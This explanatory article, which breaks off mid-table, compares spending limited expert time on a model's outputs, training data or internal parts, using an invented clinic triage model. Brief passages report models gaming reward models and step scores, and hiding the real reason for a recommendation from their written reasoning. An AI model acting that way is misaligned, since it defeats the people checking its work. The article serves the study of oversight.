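# Where Limited Expert Feedback Corrects an AI Model Best: Outputs, Training Data or Internal Components

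## The problem: few expert hours and three places to spend them

In machine learning, expert feedback is the judgement that specialists, such as physicians, lawyers or engineers, give on a model that works in their field. Developers use it to find and correct the model's faults, but it is expensive and scarce. The *oversight effort* is the expert time available for this work, counted in hours or in judgements. Developers can direct it at the model's outputs, its training data or its internal components, and researchers disagree about where an hour brings the most lasting improvement.

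Suppose a clinic uses a model that reads arriving patients' intake notes and recommends how urgently each should be seen. The model gives age too much weight, so an 82-year-old with a sprained wrist goes in ahead of a 35-year-old with chest pain. The clinic can spare 40 hours of one emergency physician's time to fix this. The fault is believable. *AI Triage in Primary Care* lists age first among the biases in such systems, since older adults are often scarce in the data that developers use.

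The model can't simply ignore age, though. Nguyen (2026), in *Age Differences in the Discrimination and Level‐Specific Risk of Emergency Severity Index*, analysed 418,025 emergency stays at one US academic center. Among patients whom staff had put at the same level of urgency, those aged 80 and over had 1.96 times the risk of death or early intensive care of those aged 18 to 64. A model corrected to ignore age would miss this added risk. That new error would be a *side effect*, a change in behaviour that nobody intended the correction to cause.

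In *output feedback*, the physician compares each of the model's recommendations with the notes and marks it right or wrong, or writes in the correct level. Engineers then train the model on the corrections. The physician doesn't need to know how the model works, but may never learn that age is causing the errors.

With *training-data feedback*, the physician reviews the past cases instead. The physician might find that one hospital put nearly everyone over 75 in the urgent queue as a matter of policy, so the recorded levels reflect that policy rather than the patients' condition. The physician relabels those cases or removes them, and the engineers retrain the model. Nobody can read a hundred thousand old cases in 40 hours, so an influence function might pick out the ones to read. It estimates how the model's behaviour would change if one training example counted slightly more or less.

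The engineers can instead ask for *component-level feedback*, which concerns parts inside the model. They show the physician a part whose activity rises with the patient's age, and the physician works out whether it responds to age itself or to something that comes with it, such as frailty or a long list of prescriptions. The engineers then reduce that part's activity. In a large network, the part would probably be a *feature*, a direction in the internal activity that tends to respond to one recognisable thing. *RealControlBench* (2026) cites work by Shan and Mueller with a result close to what the clinic wants. Switching off bias-related features reduced demographic stereotypes, and the model could still mostly recognise demographic groups.

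### How a model learns, in brief

A model is a very large set of numbers, its *parameters*, that turn an input into an output. Developers choose a *loss function*, a formula that scores how wrong the model is on one example, and then train the model by searching for parameters that minimize the total loss over all the examples. A language model first goes through a long stage called *pretraining*, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates the difference with an unfinished sentence about who was US president in 2006. A model fresh from pretraining gives the right name and then continues with text about an executive order and an internet gambling law, while a model with further training answers in two sentences and stops.

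Much of that further training uses *preference pairs*, in which a person sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a *reward model*, a second model that scores answers the way people would, and then adjust the first model until its answers score well. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets out the usual assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that people prefer one answer to another depends on the gap between the two scores. This is useful when experts are scarce, because the reward model can keep scoring answers without the physician. But it only approximates the physician's judgment, and Lambert warns that a model can learn to raise its score at the expense of the real aim.

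A neural network computes many intermediate numbers between input and output, known as its *internal activity*. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare evidence from these numbers with evidence from watching what a model does. They point out that developers choose how a model learns but not what it learns, which is why someone would want to examine its internal activity.

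In the experiments, a *random baseline* uses the same number of expert judgements as the method being tested, but on items drawn at random. A physician who reads 144 training cases will find some bad labels however the cases were picked, so a selection method deserves credit only for those it finds beyond the random baseline.

### What an hour of expert time buys

A simple account of value multiplies how many items the expert gets through by the chance that an item exposes a fault and by the number of future errors that each repair prevents. Set-up comes off the hours, and side effects come off the errors prevented:

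net errors removed = (hours available − set-up hours) × items per hour × chance that an item exposes a fault × (future errors removed − new errors caused, per fault fixed)

Suppose the clinic sees 24,000 patients a year and the model sorts 1,200 of them wrongly because of their age. The figures below are also illustrative.

| | Judging outputs | Checking training data | Inspecting internal parts |
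|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up, in expert hours | 0 | 4 | 20 |
| Items reviewed per hour | 12 | 4 | 2 |
| Items reviewed in the time left | 480 | 144 | 40 |
| Chance that an item exposes a fault | 5% | 25% | 5% |
| Faults found | 24 | 36 | 2 |
| Future errors removed per fault fixed | 10 | 15 | 350 |
| New errors caused per fault fixed | 1 | 1 | 80 |
| Net errors removed in a year | 216 | 504 | 540 |

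An expert can judge a recommendation in five minutes, but only one in twenty shows the fault, and each correction changes the model's behavior for only a handful of similar patients. A training case takes fifteen minutes, and an earlier search has narrowed the pool so that one in four is bad. Judging outputs is faster but removes fewer than half as many errors. Internal components take half an hour each, and nearly all of them turn out not to be at fault, but weakening a faulty one changes the recommendations for hundreds of patients at once, some of them for the worse.

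Internal inspection has only a small lead. An hour of inspection removes 27 errors, against 14 for an hour with the training data and 5.4 for an hour with the outputs, but set-up takes half the budget. If set-up takes 22 hours instead of 20, inspection removes only 486 errors in total, and working on the training data is the better choice. If another clinic has already built the tools and the physician can inspect for all 40 hours, the total is 1,080. The lead also disappears if side effects add 100 new errors per part instead of 80, and a physician who deleted age outright, despite Nguyen's figures, could easily do worse than that.

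Five minutes per judgment is optimistic for medicine. In *ProMedical* (2026), licensed physicians took about 30 minutes per preference pair, including checking the answers against detailed criteria. At that rate, 40 hours would cover 80 pairs. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), 20 clinicians spent 919 hours on 3,108 accepted scoring guides, or 17.7 minutes each. *JHealthBench-L* (2026) planned an hour of physicians' time per test case, half for writing the case and half for two reviewers. Trained annotators for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) needed only ten seconds to five minutes per pair, but they were judging general preference pairs. If the triage physician needed half an hour per recommendation, judging outputs would remove 36 errors in 40 hours.

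An item exposes a fault only if the fault is there and the expert notices it. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on safety-related questions. Committees of three, working without AI help, were right on 62.5% of the items, but on only 36.7% of those that one of the AI models had got wrong, where a correction would have been useful. These raters came from an online work platform and the questions were deliberately hard, so a physician judging questions in their own field should do better. But no expert is certain to notice a fault, and *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) adds that human inspectors miss rare faults disproportionately often, so checking a very accurate model can cost more than checking a mediocre one.

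Versions of this calculation are old. Active learning lets an algorithm choose which items a person should label next. *A Survey of Active Learning for Natural Language Processing* (2022) describes "return on investment" selection, which divides the expected benefit of labelling an item by the cost of the label. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) works from a more exact rule for splitting a fixed budget of human labels among many tasks. Each task has an importance *w*, a cost per label *c*, and a difficulty *A*, which is the variation in human answers that remains after making the best use of the AI's prediction. With *n* labels, the expected squared error on the task is roughly *A*/*n*, so each further label helps less than the one before. The total error, weighted by importance, is smallest within the budget when each task gets labels in proportion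 to √(*wA*/*c*). With equal importance and label cost, a task four times as difficult therefore gets twice as many labels.

The table leaves out that kind of diminishing return. It counts every fault as new, but the twentieth over-promoted wrist sprain probably teaches the model less than the first. Ye and colleagues also show roughly when careful division is worth the effort. In a real survey with 68 questions, their method matched an even split with at most 4.5% fewer labels. In constructed scenarios where importance, cost and difficulty all varied together, its error was up to 40% lower. Their rule divides labels among tasks of one general kind, so applying it to outputs, training cases and internal parts is an extrapolation. If the three differ as much as the table assumes, choosing between them should matter more than small adjustments within any one.

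### Where the expert looks and where the change is made

Each of the three options in the triage case combines a decision about what to show the expert with a decision about what to change afterwards. *Perspectives on Incorporating Expert Feedback into Model Updates* (Chen, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022) separates the two. It classifies feedback as either *observation feedback*, which concerns particular data points, or *domain feedback*, which is a general statement about the subject. It classifies updates by whether the engineer changes the dataset, the loss function or the parameter space (the set of models that training can reach), which gives six combinations of feedback and update.

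| | Change the dataset | Change the loss function | Change the parameter space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation feedback | Add or relabel chosen cases | Penalise the model for treating two people differently when an expert judges them alike | Add or remove an input that the model uses |
| Domain feedback | Turn a general rule into labels for unlabelled cases | Add a penalty for breaking a fairness constraint | Edit the weights of a simple model by hand |

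In one of their examples, which closely resembles the clinic's problem, a lawyer looks at a model that predicts reoffending and says that a certain factor usually has limited importance. The engineer can generate training data in which the factor is no longer correlated with the outcome, or leave the data alone and add a term to the loss function that penalises sensitivity to the factor. Both options use the same remark and take the same amount of the lawyer's time.

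An expert may find a fault in one place and engineers may fix it in another. The triage physician might discover the trouble with age by inspecting an internal component, and the engineers might still fix it by relabelling training cases. *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (2021), a survey of work in which people correct language models after seeing explanations of their behaviour, also treats people's responses to the explanation and the repair of the model as separate steps. An experiment showing that inspecting internal components helps experts recognise a fault therefore does not by itself show that changing those components is the best way to fix it.

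Chen and colleagues restrict their scheme to supervised learning, where every example comes with a right answer. They leave out reinforcement learning, so the scheme has no obvious place for the preference pairs and reward models behind today's chatbots. It is also meant for experts who don't know how a model works, and the direct editing it describes suits small, transparent models. Chen and colleagues ask which update makes the most of one piece of feedback, but leave the question open. They call it naive to measure this by counting the feedback needed for a given change, because kinds of feedback differ in what they cost to collect.

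### Oversight as a matter of cost

AI safety researchers call a wider form of this problem *scalable oversight*. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) gives the two definitions they use. The older one, from 2016, is about making effective use of limited human oversight in training. The newer one, from *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), is about supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs.

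On the older view, the difficulty is mostly that careful checking takes too much expert time. The physician could settle almost any single triage decision by reading the full record and telephoning the patient a week later, but couldn't do this 24,000 times a year. The clinic therefore has to choose how much time to spend on each case, which determines how subtle a fault it can catch. It can also choose between many rough labels and fewer good ones, which *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* treats as a problem in microeconomics because in practice neither the number nor the quality is fixed.

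Recent experience at AI companies supports this view, at least for now. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, and Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of AI work could overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work that experts cannot understand. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) uses economic theory to reach a similar conclusion, that the binding constraint is "not comprehension but verification bandwidth", meaning human time for checking.

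But experts cannot judge some outputs, however many hours they spend. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes tasks that have no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Its main example is deciding whether a body of research shows that a new AI system is safe. The paper argues that training on human approval makes matters worse on such tasks, because the mistakes that survive are the ones reviewers are least likely to catch, and some arguments may be beyond human reviewers altogether. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) states the limit formally. An evaluator who cannot tell two cases apart has to give them the same verdict, however long the evaluator looks. In its theory, a group of evaluators can tell apart every pair of cases that any one member can, so different experts may help where more hours from the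 same expert would not.

When expert hours are fixed, an output that takes too long to judge goes unchecked, just like one that experts cannot judge at all, but the two problems need different responses. Better tools and better selection can reduce the time needed to find a fault, but reading faster won't help if the expert has no chance of exposing one. The triage model's problem is time. In the cases that worry Bowkis and colleagues, an expert who cannot judge an output might still be able to judge the training example behind it or the component that produced it, and then the hours are worth moving even if the setup takes a lot of work. This hope calls for caution, though, because they count probes of a model's internals among the indirect measures whose meaning a person still has to judge.

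## The case for judging outputs, with active learning choosing which ones

Experts already know how to judge outputs. The triage physician decides every day how soon patients need care, so the clinic can collect useful feedback without training anyone or building special tools. The clinic also doesn't need access to the training data or parameters, which it may never see if it rents the model from a vendor. It always sees the recommendations, and those are what affect patients. If the physician relabels an old case, or engineers weaken an internal component, someone still has to check that the recommendations improved. The physician's judgements of recommendations can provide that check, because the clinic can hold some back to test the corrected model. It can also reuse all of them when it buys a different model.

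The weakness of judging outputs is the time experts spend on recommendations that were right. In the illustrative figures above, only one in twenty recommendations exposed a fault, which left judging outputs well behind the other two options. Supporters of output feedback hope to raise that rate with active learning, in which an algorithm picks the recommendations to judge. If 12.5% of its picks exposed a fault, the same 480 judgements would expose 60 faults and remove 540 errors, as many as internal inspection. At 15%, they would remove 648 errors.

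### How active learning works

Active learning is a loop:

1. Engineers start with a model and a large pool of unlabelled items, such as this year's intake notes.
2. The model makes a prediction for every item in the pool.
3. An *acquisition rule*, the formula that ranks unlabelled items, gives each one a score.
4. The expert labels the items with the highest scores.
5. Engineers retrain the model on all the labels so far.
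6. They repeat the cycle until the hours run out, or until the model stops improving on labels that they held back for testing.

Engineers usually ask for labels in batches, because retraining after every single one would keep the expert waiting.

The most familiar acquisition rule is uncertainty sampling, which puts the items that the model is least sure of at the top. A common measure of this is *predictive entropy*:

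H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + pₖ log₂ pₖ)

Each *p* is the probability that the model gives to one possible answer. Entropy is zero when one answer has all the probability and highest when every answer has an equal share. Suppose the triage model gives these probabilities for three patients:

| Patient | Urgent | Soon | Routine | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47-year-old with abdominal pain | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 1.56 |
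| 60-year-old with dizziness | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 1.23 |
| 82-year-old with a sprained wrist | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.54 |

For the wrist, the three terms are 0.14, 0.29 and 0.11, which add up to 0.54. The physician would therefore see the abdominal pain first and the wrist last, if at all, even though the wrist is the case the model got wrong. Entropy measures the model's uncertainty, which is very low for its worst recurring error.

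Another family of rules uses a committee of models, trained from different random starting points or on different samples of the data. If *pₘ* is the probability that model *m* gives to an answer, and *p̄* is the average over *M* models, their disagreement is the variance:

disagreement = (1/M) × Σ (pₘ − p̄)²

A close relative is the *expected information* from a label, meaning how much the answer should tell the engineers about which of the models is right:

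expected information = H(p̄) − (1/M) × Σ H(pₘ)

Two yes-or-no cases can both have an average probability of 50%, one because every model gives 50% and the other because half the models give 90% and half give 10%. The entropy of the average is 1 bit in both, so uncertainty sampling can't separate them. The expected information is zero when all the models agree on 50%, since the label would be close to a coin toss. When they split, it is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits, because the label would count against half the models. Choosing cases by expected information improves on entropy, but it probably wouldn't select the wrist sprain for review either, because models that all learned from the same skewed records would all send the 82-year-old to the front.

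*Diversity* rules pay no attention to doubt. They spread the labels out, for instance by choosing the item whose nearest already-labelled neighbour is furthest away:

next item = the x that maximises min distance(x, s), over all labelled items s

Choosing diverse examples keeps a batch from filling up with ten nearly identical cases of chest pain, and it can find mistakes that the model makes with confidence. But it finds them only by covering every kind of case, which uses up labels. Many practical systems therefore combine diversity with a measure of the model's uncertainty.

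### Which two answers to compare

Much output feedback on language models consists of preference pairs, so the algorithm has to choose two answers rather than a single item. With *r* for an answer's score, the Bradley-Terry formula is:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Engineers can only estimate the true gap, with a margin of error that shrinks as labels come in. Recent papers give opposite advice about which pairs to show the expert.

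Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, favour near-ties in which the winner is still in doubt. Their practical rule ranks pairs by *remaining uncertainty*, the margin of error minus the size of the estimated gap. An invented example shows how this differs from older rules:

| Pair | Estimated gap | Margin of error | Plausible range | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
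| A | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 to 5.0 | −1.0 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.6 to 1.0 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 to 0.4 | 0.2 |

Ranking by margin of error alone puts pair A first, although its winner is already clear. Ranking by closeness alone puts pair C first, although less is left to learn about it. Ranking by remaining uncertainty puts pair B first. Zhao and Jun prove that the difference can be large in a simple case with *d* unrelated pairs, where one pair has a small gap ε and the rest have clear winners. A rule that uses only the margin of error needs labels in proportion to *d*/ε², while theirs needs them in proportion to *d* + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and a gap of 0.1, that is 10,000 labels against 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

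On a public dataset of human preferences from Anthropic, choosing examples to label with Zhao and Jun's rule led to better predictions of held-out preferences than choosing at random or with four other rules, averaged over 50 runs. Plain uncertainty sampling lagged at first but nearly caught up. The paper plots the results as curves and gives no single figure for labels saved. The experiment trained only a small scoring layer on top of a frozen language model, and the paper leaves open how much a better reward model improves the model that learns from it.

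*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) favors pairs in which one answer is probably much better than the other. For each prompt, 30 language models write answers, and a committee of small networks estimates each answer's score and margin of error. One of the paper's two selection rules, DeltaUCB, picks the pair with the largest score gap possible within those margins. Models fine-tuned on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by the paper's rules beat models fine-tuned on 60,000 random pairs. Reward models needed more pairs, about 40,000, to match training on the full set.

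In the same tests, three established rules for choosing pairs did worse than random choice. One chose the most uncertain pair, and the other two mostly ended up comparing two good answers. The three rules raised the fine-tuned model's average benchmark score by 0.016 to 0.023, compared with 0.046 for random pairs and 0.120 for DeltaUCB. Melikidze and colleagues think that two strong answers of similar quality give the model a weak and noisy training signal.

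This conflict arises partly because the labels serve different purposes. Zhao and Jun want a reward model that ranks every pair correctly, and it is most likely to fail on near-ties. Melikidze and colleagues mainly train the language model directly on the labelled pairs, so each pair also has to show a clear difference between a better and a worse output.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale*, by Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), separates choosing pairs for the rater from choosing pairs to train the language model. The model writes 16 answers to each prompt, and 100 small networks predict which answer in each possible pair a rater would choose. The rater gets the pair on which those predictions vary most. For a question about the sentiment of a comment, that pair was "positive" and "Neutral", while the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The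 rater's choice updates the reward model, and the language model then trains mostly on the answers that the reward model scores highest and lowest, where the preference is clearer. This is only a partial explanation, because DeltaUCB also produced the best reward model in the tests by Melikidze and colleagues.

With fewer than 20,000 labels, the DeepMind system matched conventional training on 200,000. Some of that tenfold saving comes from gathering labels on the model's newest answers throughout training, which beat the conventional method even with random pairs. Asghari and colleagues put the savings in earlier work at two to five times. They also project a thousandfold saving at a million labels, but they extrapolate well beyond their data to get that figure. Li and Yan (2025) support a similar aim with theory in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human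 Feedback*. Their method directs comparisons at the score differences that matter most for improving the model, rather than at uncertainty in general.

An algorithm can also choose the prompts. A model gives much the same answer every time it is asked whether it is an AI assistant, so comparing two of those answers teaches it little. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, identify such prompts by the low variance of the predicted preferences between the model's own answers. They prove that the upper limit on the training update from a prompt shrinks with the cube root of that variance, so one-eighth of the variance gives half the limit. Using existing labels, they found that training on the 10% of prompts with the highest variance produced a better model than training on the full dataset.

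No experts labeled anything for these experiments. Melikidze and colleagues used an AI judge, Asghari and colleagues simulated the raters with a larger model, and the others reused labels from existing datasets. This makes large comparisons affordable, but it treats every label as requiring the same effort. A physician would probably need longer for a near-tie than for an obvious choice, and halving the number of labels saves no time if each remaining label takes twice as long.

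Melikidze and colleagues also tested an approach that needs no labels. They paired answers from a large and a small model of the same family and assumed that the large model's answer was better. This raised the average score by 0.137, slightly more than their own rules did. The approach was much weaker for training reward models and under other training methods, and in a specialist field the larger model may share the smaller one's mistakes. On general tasks, though, expert feedback should outperform this cheaper alternative if it is to be worth paying for.

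### Expert labels at Google Ads

*Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) describes a study from Google's advertising business in which specialists did the labelling. Google wanted models to detect ads that break its policies, such as clickbait. Fewer than 1% of ads in real traffic are clickbait, so an expert reading ads at random would see hardly any.

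A language model with no special training for the task first labels a large pool of ads as clickbait or benign, using a description of clickbait. An algorithm then groups the ads in each class into clusters of similar ones. Where a clickbait cluster overlaps a benign cluster, the model probably can't distinguish the two classes reliably, so the algorithm looks there for pairs of very similar ads with opposite labels. Experts judge those pairs. If there are too many for the budget, the algorithm prioritizes pairs that cover more of the pool, to keep the examples diverse. The engineers split the expert labels at random, fine-tune the model on one part and test it on the other, and repeat the process until the model matches the experts or stops improving.

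Policy experts sometimes disagree about an ad, so the study has no answer key. It measures agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Correcting for chance agreement matters when one class is rare. Two people who each labeled 95% of ads benign at random would agree on 90.5% of them, but their kappa would be 0, where 1 means perfect agreement.

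Krause and Chang tried the procedure on a simpler and a harder task, with models of 1.8 billion and 3.25 billion parameters. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on about 100,000 labels from crowd workers.

| Kappa | Simpler task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with each other | .81 | .78 |
| Crowd workers with experts | .59 | .41 |
| 1.8B model, crowd labels → expert labels | .24 → .25 | .13 → .13 |
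| 3.25B model, crowd labels → expert labels | .36 → .56 | .23 → .38 |

About 450 expert-rated examples for the simpler task and 250 for the harder one replaced the 100,000 crowd labels. The larger model's agreement with experts rose by more than half on both tasks, while the smaller model's hardly changed despite the much smaller training set. Neither model agreed with the experts nearly as closely as the experts agreed with each other. Google reports that its production systems, which use even larger models, have reduced the number of examples needed by a factor of up to 10,000.

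The work took more expert time than one would expect from those counts, because two experts rated each example and the engineers set some examples aside for testing. The simpler task had roughly 400 examples for training and 250 for testing, so it took about 1,300 judgements. At two minutes each, that would be 43 hours, close to the clinic's whole budget.

The study also changed more than how the ads were selected. The experts' labels were far more consistent than the crowd's, and Krause and Chang say their method needs a kappa above .8 between raters to beat crowd labels reliably. The share of positive examples also rose from about 5% to about 40%. The study included no models trained on randomly chosen ads with expert labels, or on a simple balanced sample, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the clustering. The test ads came out of the same selection process as the training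 ads, which may favour the models trained on the selected ads. The result is good evidence that a few hundred careful judgements can replace a very large number of poor ones. It is much weaker evidence for the method of choosing ads, and in other trials random choice has done as well as careful selection.

### Sending people the AI's likely mistakes

AI systems can now label most easy items correctly, so another way to save expert time is to let an AI label everything and have people check the labels that look wrong. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) does this with preference pairs. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o first picks a winner in every pair. Engineers then train a reward model on those choices, use it to score both items in each pair, and subtract the loser's score from the winner's. A large positive difference means the label fits the pattern in the rest of the data,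 while a difference near or below zero means it doesn't and GPT-4o may have made a mistake. The engineers automatically reverse the labels with the most negative differences and send people the next most suspicious ones.

A new reward model then learns from the AI labels that seem most reliable and from the human labels, each repeated several times to give it more weight. The new model produces a new ranking, people check another batch, and the cycle repeats. The last reward model relabels the whole dataset.

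Having people label 6% of the pairs in Anthropic's preference data raised accuracy from 74.7% with GPT-4o alone to 89.6%. On a set of Reddit summaries, having them label 7% raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. Each human label added 15.9 times as much accuracy as a randomly placed one on the Anthropic data, and 5.3 times as much on the summaries. A language model trained on the resulting Anthropic data won 58.1% of comparisons with its starting version, compared with 52.5% when the same number of human labels were placed at random and 55.7% when people labelled every pair.

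These numbers overstate the benefit of choosing which pairs people label. When Xu and colleagues kept the targeted human labels but neither repeated them nor removed doubtful AI labels, accuracy on the Anthropic data rose only from 75.0% to 75.8% after five rounds. With both steps, it reached 87.7%. The random baseline mixed human labels in with the AI's, so much of its disadvantage must come from how it used the labels rather than from which pairs people saw.

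The human labels came from the original datasets, and Xu and colleagues had first reversed 20 to 25% of them, wherever a reward model trained on the full set disagreed. They show that this improved the data, but it also makes the remaining labels easier for any other reward model to predict. And 6% of a dataset with 161,000 pairs is still more than 9,600 comparisons, which would take about 4,800 hours at the half-hour per pair that physicians needed in *ProMedical*.

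Like entropy, the method also misses consistent errors. If GPT-4o consistently ranked older patients too high, the reward model would learn this from its labels, and the wrong labels would seem to fit perfectly. Xu and colleagues guard against this by having people check a sample of the best-fitting labels, less than 0.1% of the data. For the clinic's 24,000 patients, that is fewer than 24 cases. If 5% of the best-fitting labels were wrong, the physician would expect to find about one error in the sample and could easily dismiss it as chance.

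*When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) targets confident mistakes more directly. A model tries each problem several times and treats its most common answer as correct. Training on these majority answers helps at first and then fails badly, because wrong majorities reinforce themselves. The paper's remedy is to obtain the true answers to some of the problems. To choose these problems, one small classifier predicts whether the majority is right, and another predicts how much the true answer would change the training signal. Suppose five of eight attempts agree on a wrong answer. By the paper's measure, the correction is worth twice as much when the other three attempts are right as when they are also wrong, because the model then has correct attempts to imitate as well.

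With true answers for 20% of the problems, this method beat training without labels and closed much of the gap to training with answers for all of them. In a preliminary test, ranking by the actual size of the correction prevented the collapse, while random selection did not. The classifiers can find confident mistakes only because they have learned from earlier true answers what such mistakes look like. The clinic would similarly need to spend part of its budget on cases the model seems sure about.

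### Feedback on written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. An expert can judge this text without access to the model's internal components, so it counts as output. It can also show where a fault arose, which is the main reason to look inside a model. If the triage model writes that a patient is 82 and should therefore go first, the physician can mark that sentence as wrong and see immediately that age is the problem.

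*The Critical Horizon* (2026) distinguishes *outcome supervision*, which labels only the final result, from *process supervision*, which labels every step. It also describes a compromise that labels every *k*-th step. Process supervision is expensive because an expert has to evaluate each step of each answer. In a medical example from *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026), annotators read the whole case, mark each segment of the model's reasoning as correct, incorrect or uncertain, and comment on any segment that is not clearly correct. A segment can fail because it leaves out an important qualification, even if everything in it is true.

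The best-known use of active learning to choose which outputs people judge is *Let's Verify Step by Step*. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions to mathematics problems, or nearly 11 labels per solution. To avoid wasting labels on obvious errors, they showed people "convincing wrong-answer" solutions. Their current reward model rated these solutions highly, but the final answers were wrong, so the model had to be mistaken about at least one step in each. In a smaller experiment, each label chosen this way was worth about 2.6 chosen uniformly, although a large model supplied the labels instead of people. Retraining the selecting model between rounds, as the standard active-learning loop requires, was unstable and brought no benefit.

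This rule finds the confident mistakes that entropy misses, but it needs final answers to check against. Mathematics problems come with answers, and a clinic could get something similar by searching its records for patients whom the model ranked as urgent but who went home an hour later with a bandage. The search would take no physician time and would put the sprained wrist at the top of the list.

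Without an answer key, engineers must rely on the model's uncertainty to choose which outputs to label. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, select a solution if the step-checking model is uncertain about any step up to the first error it detects, or if its scoring layers disagree about any of those steps. With half the labels, they matched the score from training on the full dataset and beat random selection by 3.3 percentage points. Using uncertainty and disagreement together worked better than using either alone. The labels again came from a language model. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses no step labels. Its method rewards a model for correctly judging whether a final answer is right, which also improves the model's checking of the steps. Where final answers are easy to verify,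 experts may therefore have little reason to label steps by hand.

*VeriGate* (2026) warns that models can learn to game step scores, just as they can game other reward models. But an expert who sees only a model's answers can miss flaws in its reasoning. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) found that when models learned from a stronger model's written reasoning, their answers to three sets of medical questions improved while their written steps became less reliable. AI judges labelled the steps and a clinical expert checked 150 of them, so the evidence is stronger for the direction of the change than for its exact size.

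That audit tested whether the steps were true, not whether the model used them to reach its answer. The written reasoning may omit what drove the recommendation. If a physician marks the sentence about age as wrong, the model could learn to stop writing it but still move patients up the queue because of their age.

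## The case for checking training data, with influence functions pointing to the examples

Supporters of training-data feedback argue that a model's faults come mostly from its examples, so people should correct the examples. If the triage model puts older patients first because one hospital's records did, correcting its recommendations leaves the cause in place. Engineers who retrain with the same loss on the same records should expect much the same model, so the fault is likely to return. The clinic can use corrected records to train every later model, but it loses a change to one model's internal parts when it replaces that model.

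One bad source can also cause many bad outputs. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model on 5,900 examples of harmful career advice and asked it 44 questions, many of them on other subjects. About 45% of its answers were harmful. Fine-tuning on a random 5% of the examples, or about 300, did as much damage as using the full set. An expert judging this model's outputs would find faults in answers on many subjects, all caused by the same fine-tuning data.

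The difficulty is finding the examples responsible, which is the purpose of an influence function.

### How an influence function works

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought the method into modern machine learning from statistics. The derivation starts from ordinary training, which finds the parameters θ̂ that minimise the average loss *R* over *n* examples:

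R(θ) = (1/n) × Σ L(zᵢ, θ)

1. Give one example, *z*, a little extra weight ε. Training now minimises R(θ) + ε L(z, θ), and the best parameters move from θ̂ to θ̂ + Δ.
2. At a minimum the *gradient* is zero. The gradient, written ∇, lists how fast the loss changes as each parameter changes. At the new optimum, therefore, ∇R(θ̂ + Δ) + ε ∇L(z, θ̂ + Δ) = 0.
3. Since ε is small, Δ is small too. The gradient of *R* was zero at the old optimum, and after a short step it is about HΔ. *H* is the *Hessian*, a table of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves in every direction. Ignoring the tiny terms in ε × Δ, the condition becomes HΔ + ε ∇L(z, θ̂) = 0.
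4. Solving for the shift gives Δ = −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).
5. Let *f* be the behaviour of interest, such as the urgency score for one patient. It changes by its own gradient times Δ. Dividing by ε gives the influence:

influence of z on f = −∇f(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

The last term, ∇L, is the gradient of the example's loss with respect to the parameters, and it is close to zero if the model already fits the example well. H⁻¹ converts this gradient into a change in the parameters. The change is large in directions that barely affect the loss on the other examples, and very small in directions that would raise the loss on many of them. ∇f converts the parameter change into a change in behaviour.

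Deleting an example means setting ε to −1/n. Engineers can therefore estimate the effect of deleting each of 100,000 records without training 100,000 models. To estimate the effect of correcting a label, they subtract the example's influence with the old label from its influence with the new one, then divide by n.

### A worked example with one wrong label

Suppose a triage model multiplies a patient's number of warning signs by a single parameter, the slope, to get an urgency score. The right slope is 1. The clinic has four past cases, and in one a clerk typed an urgency score of 0 instead of 3. With half the squared error as the loss, the best slope for these records is 0.7.

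| Warning signs, *x* | Recorded urgency, *y* | Model's score, 0.7*x* | Gradient, −*x*(*y* − 0.7*x*) | Influence on the slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.7 | −0.3 | +0.04 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.4 | −1.2 | +0.16 |
| 3 | 0 (should be 3) | 2.1 | +6.3 | −0.84 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.8 | −4.8 | +0.64 |

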